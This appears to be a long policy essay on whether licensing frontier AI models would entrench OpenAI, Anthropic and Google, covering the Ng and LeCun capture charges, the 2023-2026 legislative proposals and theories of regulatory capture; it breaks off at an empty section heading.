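# Would Licensing Frontier AI Models Entrench the Leading AI Companies?

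## The charge, and what a license for an AI model would be

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Some researchers, executives and politicians fear that such a model could cause a catastrophe and want governments to license frontier development. A developer would legally need permission from a public authority before training a new frontier model, or before releasing one. Critics say licensing would help the leading companies more than it would improve safety.

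An incumbent is a company that already sells in a market. In frontier AI, the leading incumbents are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An entrant is a company, nonprofit or research group that is trying to start building frontier models, or might try to. Critics say a license would burden entrants more than incumbents and so entrench the incumbents, which in this debate means strengthening their position for a long time. Many add that some incumbents ask for licensing because they expect this benefit. The best-known critics making this argument are Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years.

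### How a license differs from lighter rules

Governments have less restrictive tools than a license, and people on both sides of the argument often fail to distinguish them. Suppose a company finishes training a model on Monday and wants to sell access to it on Tuesday. A disclosure rule requires the company to publish certain facts, such as its test results, or send them to an agency, but it can still sell on Tuesday. Registration requires it to enter its name or its model on an official list, and the agency records the entry without judging the model. In an audit, an outsider checks the company's safety work against a standard. A bad audit may embarrass the company or expose it to a fine, but the auditor cannot stop the sale unless the law adds that power. Under a license, the company must apply, and the sale is unlawful until officials have reviewed and approved the application.

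A license therefore shifts the burden of delay and doubt from the agency to the company. Under a disclosure rule, an agency that objects to a model has to find legal grounds and open a case, and the model stays on sale in the meantime. Under a license, the model stays off the market until the agency approves it, so a backlog at an understaffed office holds up the applicant's release. The agency can usually withdraw a license too, which gives it power over the company long after the first approval. In practice the categories overlap. A registry that is allowed to refuse entries is effectively a license, and a law can make a clean audit a condition of release.

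Lawmakers can require a license to train a model or a license to release it. A license to train comes before the model exists, so officials can judge only the company's plans for computation, data center security and testing. The argument for licensing this early is that a model can cause harm before release, since thieves can steal it from the company's servers and staff can misuse it. A license to release comes after training, when testers can examine the model itself. If the regulator bases its decision on evidence from required tests, as with new drugs, this is approval regulation. Just before release is also the last useful time to refuse an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because nobody can recall the copies afterward.

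Training and release licenses would affect a new company differently. A company refused a training license has not yet spent much, but it also has nothing to show investors, while one refused a release license has already paid for training. While waiting for a release license, a new company with only one model earns nothing from it, whereas an incumbent can keep selling last year's model.

### Barriers to entry and regulatory capture

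A barrier to entry is an obstacle that newcomers must overcome and that established companies either never faced or have already overcome. Frontier AI already has a high one, since training a leading model costs billions of dollars. A license would add another. It is unclear how high that barrier would be, and a barrier may be worth having if it keeps out something dangerous.

Regulatory capture is a stronger accusation than entrenchment. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. A license that incumbents lobbied for is therefore not capture if it serves the public. Nor is a license that shuts out newcomers if industry had no part in it, though that is still entrenchment.

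Wei and colleagues also observe that most people who speak of regulatory capture in AI mean a version that goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 work, in which incumbents support stringent rules, including licenses, to block new competitors. But most of the 17 experts they interviewed in January and February 2024 feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most did not think US policy had yet been captured. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish which danger is larger, but they do show that capture can make rules either stricter or weaker, so evidence that AI companies influence policy is not yet evidence that they want licenses.

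### How the charge arose in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Later that month he signed a one-sentence public statement with hundreds of others, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. The statement, printed in full by Fortune (2023), listed "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no policy proposal, though Fortune described the signatories as calling for urgent regulation. A suspicious observer could connect the two events, because the head of a leading lab had asked for licensing and warned of extinction in the same month.

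The suspicion was in print by September, when Mollman (2023) reported the complaints of Bill Gurley, a well-known Silicon Valley investor, in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*. LeCun made the same charge on 19 October, telling the Financial Times, "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He attributed the calls for regulation to a "superiority complex" among leading companies that trusted only themselves to build AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

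Ten days later, in a post on X quoted by Futurism, he wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry." His complaint about Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the worried scientists with whom he had shared the Turing Award, was that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. According to DailyAI, he predicted that a small number of companies on the US West Coast and in China would end up controlling AI platforms, and through them people's "entire digital diet."

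Ng's version appeared in the same weeks and was aimed at licensing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he told The Australian Financial Review that two bad ideas, that AI could make humanity extinct and that burdensome licensing was the remedy, combined into a "massively, colossally dumb idea". He said that some large technology companies were spreading the fear because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which fits badly with a big-company plot. Elon Musk replied that the danger lay in computing clusters that cost billions of dollars, not in a startup in a garage.

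That December, Ng made the argument more carefully in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, where he granted that some people who warn of catastrophe are sincere. He then listed incentives to exaggerate: nonprofits raise money on fear, individuals earn speaking fees, and large companies can use fear to win licensing or reporting rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them. Because he included reporting rules, the charge extends well beyond licenses. Ng still wanted government to regulate applications, such as medical devices, but not the underlying technology, and he asked for mandatory transparency from companies with very large numbers of users.

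### How Ng and LeCun put it now

Ng set out his recent views most fully in a June 2026 letter in The Batch, his education company's newsletter. The White House had just issued an executive order on frontier models, which Ng called "a reasonable compromise." As an example of regulation to avoid, he gave the rules on hair braiding, which he considers worse than no rule. Because braiding carries a small risk of spreading lice or disease, many US states require hundreds of hours of training before anyone may do it for money.

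This is a fair argument about proportion, but it applies poorly to frontier AI. A safety review might be a light burden for a company that spends billions on a model, unlike hundreds of hours for someone opening a braiding shop. The example also depends on the risk being tiny, and in the same letter Ng accepts that one AI risk is not. He writes that Anthropic's Mythos model was a significant advance in automatically finding vulnerabilities in code. He expects defenders to gain in the long run, since they can patch what they find. Until then, attackers, including nation states, may exploit weaknesses that nobody has had the resources to fix, and Ng calls this "a legitimate risk" that deserves proportionate measures.

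In his 2023 statement, Ng already accepted that a state might use advanced AI to attack a regional bank with no comparable defenses, though he recommended only better defenses and spreading good security practice. By 2026 he also welcomed a framework in which labs voluntarily share models with the government. Because the sharing is voluntary, his concession doesn't commit him to supporting a license, and he worries that a real danger will give lobbyists a stronger argument than science fiction did.

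Ng returned to the companies' motives in August, on the podcast *Silicon Valley Girl*. The Chinese portal 网易, in *吴恩达最新播客* (2026), quoted him in English as saying that a handful of leading companies had been fearmongering to get rules that would create "an unfair playing field that favors incumbents." He said a company that has spent billions on a model finds it inconvenient when someone else gives one away. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) cautioned that these claims about motive were unproven and that Ng runs several AI ventures himself. In September he told Bloomberg TV that the industry was again stoking fear of extinction to get publicity and shape regulation, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, noted that her outlet's own reporting on the posts that followed had found imitation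 rather than coordination.

LeCun, who has left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, has sharpened his attack on Amodei. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). He was responding to a video of Amodei telling senators that a developer can monitor a model it controls and cut off a user, but can do neither once it releases the weights. *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, traced the clip to a July 2023 hearing.

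GPT-2 is a reasonable example for LeCun to cite. OpenAI, where Amodei was then vice president of research, held back the full model as too dangerous. When Cornell researchers later scored the credibility of its output on a ten-point scale, the full version got 6.91 and a model half its size got 6.72, according to 凤凰网. The warning looks overdone in hindsight, but that does not make it dishonest, and we can infer little from it about models that find software flaws on their own. LeCun's objection is also broader than a quarrel with Anthropic. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June he had invoked the printing press to argue against US limits on foreign access to Anthropic's own models, and those limits can hardly have helped the company.

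Anthropic replied, in a July post by Amodei, that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Masnick (2026) retorted in the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company merely wants to ban "everything that makes them good." David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Whether mandatory testing amounts to a license depends on whether the developer must wait for a passing result before releasing a model.

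### The claims inside the charge

Ng and LeCun combine several claims, and a reader can accept some without accepting others. The most basic is that a license costs an entrant more, relative to its budget, than it costs an incumbent, because fees, legal staff and months of waiting are roughly fixed amounts. Testing this claim requires estimates of how compliance costs compare with what developers spend and earn, as well as evidence from other licensed industries, including studies of occupational licenses.

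Even a very high cost helps the incumbents little unless it falls on firms able to challenge them, which is why Musk's remark about garages matters. Many proposals apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. A high threshold would exempt most startups, but it might still cover the few that have raised enough money to be a threat. Comparing the proposals' texts with a count of who trains models of what size can settle much of this. Ng rejects training computation as the measure. In his 2023 statement he compared regulating large models to regulating powerful electric motors, and proposed that duties grow with a product's reach, so that a service with 100 million users has more duties than a research project with 100. Such a rule would spare most newcomers, which suggests that he objects to who bears the burden.

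The claim that incumbents steer the rules needs different evidence: testimony, draft bills, lobbying records, and above all what companies oppose in specific proposed texts. This part of the debate is also the most personal, and the accusers have interests too. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* pointed out in 2023 that LeCun's employer stood to profit if its free models became a standard platform, though it also described him as eminent enough to choose an employer that shared his views. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate talk about capture is sincere, citing both LeCun and testimony by Altman among their examples.

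The motives of the people proposing a license don't determine whether it would entrench the leading companies. Even if every executive who ever asked for a license wanted to hold back rivals, it might still prevent a disaster, or bind only the companies that had asked for it. Scientists with nothing to gain could also draft a license with a two-year review that only the richest applicants would get through. Proof of a selfish motive is a good reason to read a draft closely and ask who chose the threshold, but the effect has to be shown separately.

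The last claim, that the market would stay open without a license, usually goes unstated, but the charge that a license would close the market depends on it. Prices, the arrival of new developers and the gap between open-weight and closed models are all relevant to whether it is true. Some of the evidence counts against the critics. The issue of The Batch that carried Ng's letter on hair braiding also reported that Alibaba, long a major supplier of open-weight models, had kept the weights of its top models closed since late 2025, apparently to earn more from them. If commercial pressure is already reducing the number of competitors, licensing deserves less of the blame for a concentrated market. It could also do more damage, because each entrant it turned away would be one of a smaller number.

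## What the licensing proposals say

People in this debate use "licensing" for two legal designs. Under prior permission, which is licensing in the strict sense, a developer cannot release a model until an agency approves it. Under a power to block, the developer can release the model unless the government intervenes. Agency inaction therefore keeps a model off the market under the first design but not the second. In 2023, when critics developed the argument that licensing would entrench the leading companies, the leading proposals required prior permission. Most of the federal proposals under consideration in 2026 would instead give the government a power to block. The United States has no mandatory license of any kind, and the executive order behind the government's voluntary model reviews expressly creates none, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

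### The proposals of 2023

When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also proposed safety standards built on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, and audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency. He named no threshold, no deadline for the agency and no way to appeal. Six days later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI asked that companies and open-source projects stay free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licenses or audits. That exemption would spare a startup working on small models, but one trying to catch up with OpenAI's next model would still need a license.

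Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published that month, went further and proposed licenses for both highly capable models and the data centers that run them. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the risks, arrange internal and external tests, and then run the model only in a licensed data center. The data center's operator would have to secure it and know its customers, as banks must. OpenAI already ran its models in Microsoft's data centers. A newcomer would have needed its own license and a licensed host, and Microsoft was among the few companies equipped to be that host. The rule has a safety rationale, since a regulator can hardly shut off a model without knowing where it is running. Still, of the proposals here, this one best fits Ng's image of large companies pulling up the ladder.

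In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework that proposed an independent oversight body for AI. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose AI models", such as GPT-4, would have to register with the body and hold a license. To keep the license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could also audit applicants. Developers of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition would need a license too, so the requirement would have reached small firms far from the frontier. To address part of the capture problem, the senators proposed conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. Such rules can stop an official from favoring a future employer, but they don't reduce the fixed cost of applying for a license.

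Some companies and senators wanted a dedicated regulator, and so did the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that doesn't sell AI models. Its model bill, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *RTFB*, would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with emergency powers against imminent threats, and would have imposed civil and criminal liability for violations.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

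In September 2025, the same two senators introduced the pending proposal that comes closest to a license. A year later, they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. They pointed to swarms of AI agents that had hacked public websites and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the November election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

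The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Energy Department would set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. Every covered developer would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed for the program, which could include the code, the training data and the model's weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying with those duties, and deployment includes releasing an open-source model. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

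A developer must therefore cooperate with testing before release, but no clause lets the energy secretary refuse a release because the results are bad. The department only has to test the model and give the developer a formal report. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) made the bill sound stricter, describing a ban on deployment until a model meets required safety criteria. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, mentioned only submitting product information before deployment. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, also described the bill as a duty to disclose. The bill's text supports this narrower reading.

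The bill also leaves room for a stricter requirement, because it never defines what it means to participate in the program. If officials decided that a developer had not participated until their tests were finished, the program would work as a release license. The bill sets no deadline for the department and no appeal procedure of its own, so a developer facing a long delay would have to rely on the general law for suing federal agencies. The program might also lead to explicit licensing, because within 360 days the secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommends, among other things, licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

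Small developers get no exemption. The duties fall on anyone who designs, owns or "substantially modifies" a covered system, so a ten-person company that heavily retrained someone else's open-weight model could owe the same cooperation as the lab that first trained it. The department could ask it for training data it never had. The minimum fine would also burden smaller companies more. Over a year it comes to $365 million, which is nearly three-quarters of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year but a small share of what the largest technology companies earn. The 10²⁶ threshold would stay fixed until Congress approved a new definition by joint resolution, and more entrants will cross it as computation gets cheaper.

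The bill requires testers to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents," which include a significant erosion of economic competition. It does not require a similar inquiry into the program's own effect on competition.

### The Senate leadership's talks

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different kind of law. Its terms are known only from aides, a lobbyist and others close to the talks, whose accounts appear in Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce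 secretary might be able to request proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

This power would let the government block a model, and the company would have to sue. How much power the government would hold and who would run the safety tests were still under discussion. Stan (2026) said in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the fight had centered on who runs the tests. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, and Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on verification. If a law required those tests before release and a bad result kept the model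 off the market, the duty of care would become approval regulation.

On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and Cruz said the committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that Cantwell unveiled her own framework for catastrophic risks in October.

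### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June contains no license for developers. The only license it discusses is for evaluators, the outside experts who would check the developers' work. A company is covered if it builds models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered companies would

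- publish a safety framework and certify every year that they follow it;
- publish a risk report at least every six months, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research;
- hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of that report;
- protect their models against thieves, including foreign states, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

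Anthropic offers lawmakers several options for stopping a dangerous model. An agency could act when required reports are missing, when the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or when either the developer or the evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on further models from the developer until it fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic says lawmakers might restrain these powers by requiring the agency to go to court for every remedy, forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk, or giving companies a fast appeal. In its summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for authority to block or deter deployment "beyond what exists in current law".

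Anthropic chose narrowly from those options in the draft bill it then circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The government could block a release if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, noted that the draft does not also require the judge to weigh the harm of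 leaving the model on sale.

The June framework allows a remedy when a risk is significant, and emergency measures before the court has ruled when it is imminent. The draft allows a block only when the risk is imminent. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves, which removes the standards the framework proposed for them. Hashim argues that the bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, partly because it would keep state legislatures and courts from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds.

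Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wants a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law and probably needed another look. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply and rejects the comparison, arguing that a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft, though Cimino's firmest promise concerned the override of state laws.

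Nearly all of this criticism came from people who found the draft too weak. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had feared that danger, while Ng and LeCun describe the reverse. The Chinese business outlet Huxiu did make a version of Ng and LeCun's charge. Its *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026) argued that companies already at the table could adapt to the rules most cheaply, while a latecomer would have to pay a great deal to enter. It also observed that no publicly known AI accident would have met the draft's threshold for a block. The test concerns what a model might do next, so past accidents are weaker evidence than they seem, but they do suggest that courts would rarely grant a block. If so, the power to block would keep few entrants out, and the expense Huxiu describes must come from the evaluators, reports and security programs that a company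 needs once it grows past the size limits.

Anthropic's position has since changed. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with the access of an employee, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without people), and pacing the frontier. Licensing is not among them, but the speed limit would restrict development itself, which none of the blocking powers in Anthropic's earlier position did. It would also bind the leading companies first.

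### Who would carry the burden

| Proposal | What triggers the duty | Who decides | Who must prove what | Deadline and appeal | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Capability above an unnamed level | New agency, before the activity | Developer: that it meets safety standards, with outside audits | Neither specified | Less capable models |
| Microsoft's blueprint, May 2023 | A highly capable model, or a data center that runs one | New agency, before the activity | Developer and data center operator: that they meet license conditions | Neither specified | Less capable models |
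| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | A sophisticated general-purpose model, or a high-risk use | Independent oversight body | Developer: that it runs the required safety programs | Neither specified | Nobody by size |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Energy secretary | Developer: that it has cooperated with testing | Neither in the bill | Smaller models; no company by size |
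| Senate talks, 2026 | Most advanced capabilities | Government may block; details unsettled | Developer, on request: that it takes reasonable steps | Company may sue after a block | Less advanced models |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP plus revenue or spending test | Agency, or a court at its request | Agency: that a listed violation occurred | No review before release; fast appeal as an option | Companies below either test |
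| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | For a block: imminent catastrophic risk | Federal court | Commerce Department: that the risk is imminent and large enough | Court hearing comes before any lasting block | Smaller companies, if the framework's tests apply |

The choice of trigger changes which developers are covered, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose a nonprofit has a budget of $300 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on donated computers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover it in full, but Anthropic's framework would not cover it. Now suppose a startup with no customers yet spends $1.2 billion a year on research and trains its first model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's framework would cover it, but the bill would not. The spending test therefore covers some of the well-funded challengers that incumbents have most reason to worry about, whereas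 the revenue test mostly applies to companies that already have a business to protect.

Other provisions would also burden entrants and incumbents unequally. Entrants would suffer more than incumbents from an open-ended wait before release, a flat minimum fine, and any rule that makes developers use a licensed data center they don't own. Incumbents would be more exposed to the penalties that Anthropic wants to scale to global revenue, and to the power to restrict models already in use, since an entrant has no such models. A duty to hand over weights and code could hurt either group more, because the largest labs have the most valuable secrets to lose, but a single model may be all a startup has.

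In 2023 both parts of the charge, about a license's effect and about the companies' motive, applied to the same proposals, because OpenAI and Microsoft were asking for prior permission. In 2026 they apply to different proposals. The bill closest to a license may well burden entrants, but it comes from two senators, and its text is no evidence of a company's scheme. Anthropic is an incumbent and its proposals may serve its interests, but they would not require anyone to hold a license. Neither part of the charge fits the Senate talks well, at least on the terms reported so far.

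A power to block models can still become a license in practice, without any change in the law. A company about to launch an expensive model will want to know beforehand whether the government will object, and asking is easiest for a company whose staff already talk to officials every week. How much pressure companies feel to ask depends on who must go to court. If Commerce has to win before a judge, as in Anthropic's draft, a startup can release its model and wait to see whether anyone sues. Under the Senate plan, the government could block the model first, and a startup with only one model might run out of money before its lawyers got the order lifted.

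## What economic theory predicts

Economists have several theories about who gains when a government controls entry to an industry. Most were written with railroads, oil refineries or barbers in mind, so their assumptions may not hold for frontier AI.

### Why an industry might want to be regulated

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He predicted that any industry with enough political power "will seek to control entry", because a subsidy attracts new companies that share it, whereas control over entry keeps the gains with existing companies. He used this reasoning to explain why the powerful American oil industry had obtained import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, instead of seeking cash. He also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in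 a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

A small industry can win this favor in a democracy because each company stands to gain a lot, while most voters lose too little to make learning about the policy worthwhile. Political parties also need the votes and money that an organized industry can supply. The theory assumes that there are a few organized winners and many scattered losers, and that the license can cover the market. Bus companies gain little from restricting new bus lines if passengers can share cars, and customers can buy elsewhere if a license covers only part of a national market.

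Frontier AI has the organized winners the theory requires, since a handful of companies have enormous sums at stake. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that fast innovation, concentrated resources and an industry's information advantage over its regulators make capture more likely, and cites AI tools as a prime example. But the losers are less scattered than the theory requires. Stigler expected licensing to be rarer where businesses employ the licensed workers, because employers have a reason and the means to fight it. Large companies that buy frontier models are in a similar position, and investors and open-source developers already campaign against licensing. A US license would also cover only part of the market if Americans could still download foreign open-weight models.

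Stigler's own statistical test of his theory, on occupational licensing by US states, gave it weak support because more than half of the coefficients were not significant. A 2021 retrospective in ProMarket notes that industries have often opposed new regulation, and argues that the theory explains what happens after a regulator exists better than why legislators create one. If so, AI companies might oppose licensing and still end up with the most influence over how an agency runs it.

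### Why regulators also answer to others

Stigler acknowledged limits on what an industry can get from regulation. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily consumption, while the largest could import only 3.8%. Official procedure also causes expensive delays, and politicians give powerful outsiders a say in the industry's affairs. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) made such limits central.

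In his model a regulator chooses a price p to win as much political support, M, as possible. Consumers withdraw support as the price rises, and producers give more as their profit, π, rises. The regulator's best choice satisfies

(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p

The left side is the support the regulator gains from producers by raising the price slightly, and the right side is the support it loses among consumers. Because consumers always dislike a higher price, the right side is positive, so a further price increase would still raise profit at the price the regulator chooses. That price is therefore lower than the one a cartel would choose. The regulator can also treat members of each group differently, favoring some producers and burdening others if that wins more support.

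An AI license would not set prices, so the model doesn't fit exactly, but the same bargaining could shape a license's conditions. Incumbents might get costly requirements for new entrants, small developers might get an exemption, and customers might get a deadline for licensing decisions. Peltzman also thought that oligopolies were less attractive targets for regulation, because their prices already lie between the competitive and monopoly levels and changing them wins less political support. Frontier AI resembles an oligopoly because it has a few leading companies.

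Peltzman expected regulators to favor consumers when demand grows or costs fall, and producers in a slump. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023. By Peltzman's logic, licensing rules written during such a boom should protect incumbents less than rules written after a crash.

Groups outside the AI industry may influence regulation as much as AI companies do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists groups whose interests AI threatens, including schools, healthcare, finance, lawyers and the media. Any of them might lobby a central AI regulator to slow every developer, and if they succeeded, the leading AI companies would be harmed too.

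### How a rule can hurt rivals more than its sponsor

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs enough. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman modeled a dominant firm that sets the market price and small rivals that accept it. When the rivals' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. It can benefit without driving rivals out of the market or selling at a loss. They noted that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

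Their condition for the strategy to pay can be written as

ΔMC_F ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_S)] > ΔAC_D

Here ΔMC_F is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), ΔAC_D is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and ε_S measure how strongly customers' purchases and the small firms' output respond to price. The left side is how much the price rises if the dominant firm keeps its output constant. This rise is nearly the full increase in the small firms' marginal cost if customers hardly react to price, and close to zero if they readily stop buying.

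Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, observe that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs, and they extend it to fixed ones. A flat license fee is a fixed cost, because it adds nothing to the cost of answering one more user's question. It can help an incumbent only if it causes some rivals to leave the market or never enter. A license condition that required monitoring of every query would be closer to the traditional theory, since its cost would grow with use.

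Frontier AI also has no single dominant firm. According to the R Street Institute, leadership has alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. The institute sees this competition as a reason for incumbents to seek protection. But competition also reduces what they could gain from licensing, because OpenAI's most dangerous rivals include Anthropic and Google, and a license would not remove either. Salop and Scheffman describe how all the incumbents could still gain. If entry barriers keep new firms out, an equal increase in every incumbent's costs can raise profits, provided that marginal costs rise more than average costs and customers are slow to leave. Business users complain of high switching costs, according to another R Street Institute essay, but free open-weight models give them an alternative.

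A company may support a binding rule for reasons other than excluding rivals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and the specialists that adapt it. Strong, well-placed safety standards can leave all of them better off, even though the model includes no rivals that the standards could exclude.

### When reformers and profiteers want the same law

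Bruce Yandle spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed federal regulations. He expected industry to oppose the costly ones, but some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of the regulations. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal liquor when legal sellers are closed. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriches the bootleggers.

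Yandle thought regulators had their own interests and preferred simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. An AI agency with the same preference might require identical paperwork from every applicant, which would burden the smallest ones most.

The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and incumbents as the bootleggers, while granting that many advocates are sincere. The comparison works fairly well for 2023, when OpenAI, Microsoft and some safety advocates all wanted licensing. It works less well for 2026, when safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill as too weak. Incumbents also differ from bootleggers because they would need a license to operate, while a bootlegger does business outside the law he supports. The nearest equivalent to a bootlegger would be a developer that the license didn't reach, perhaps one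 abroad or just below the compute threshold.

Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that Yandle's article leaves out voters. The R Street Institute cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits as high. With that much public worry, politicians could have reason to support licensing even if no company stood to profit. The Baptists may also be right about the danger, regardless of who else gains from the law.

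### A worked example of fixed cost and delay

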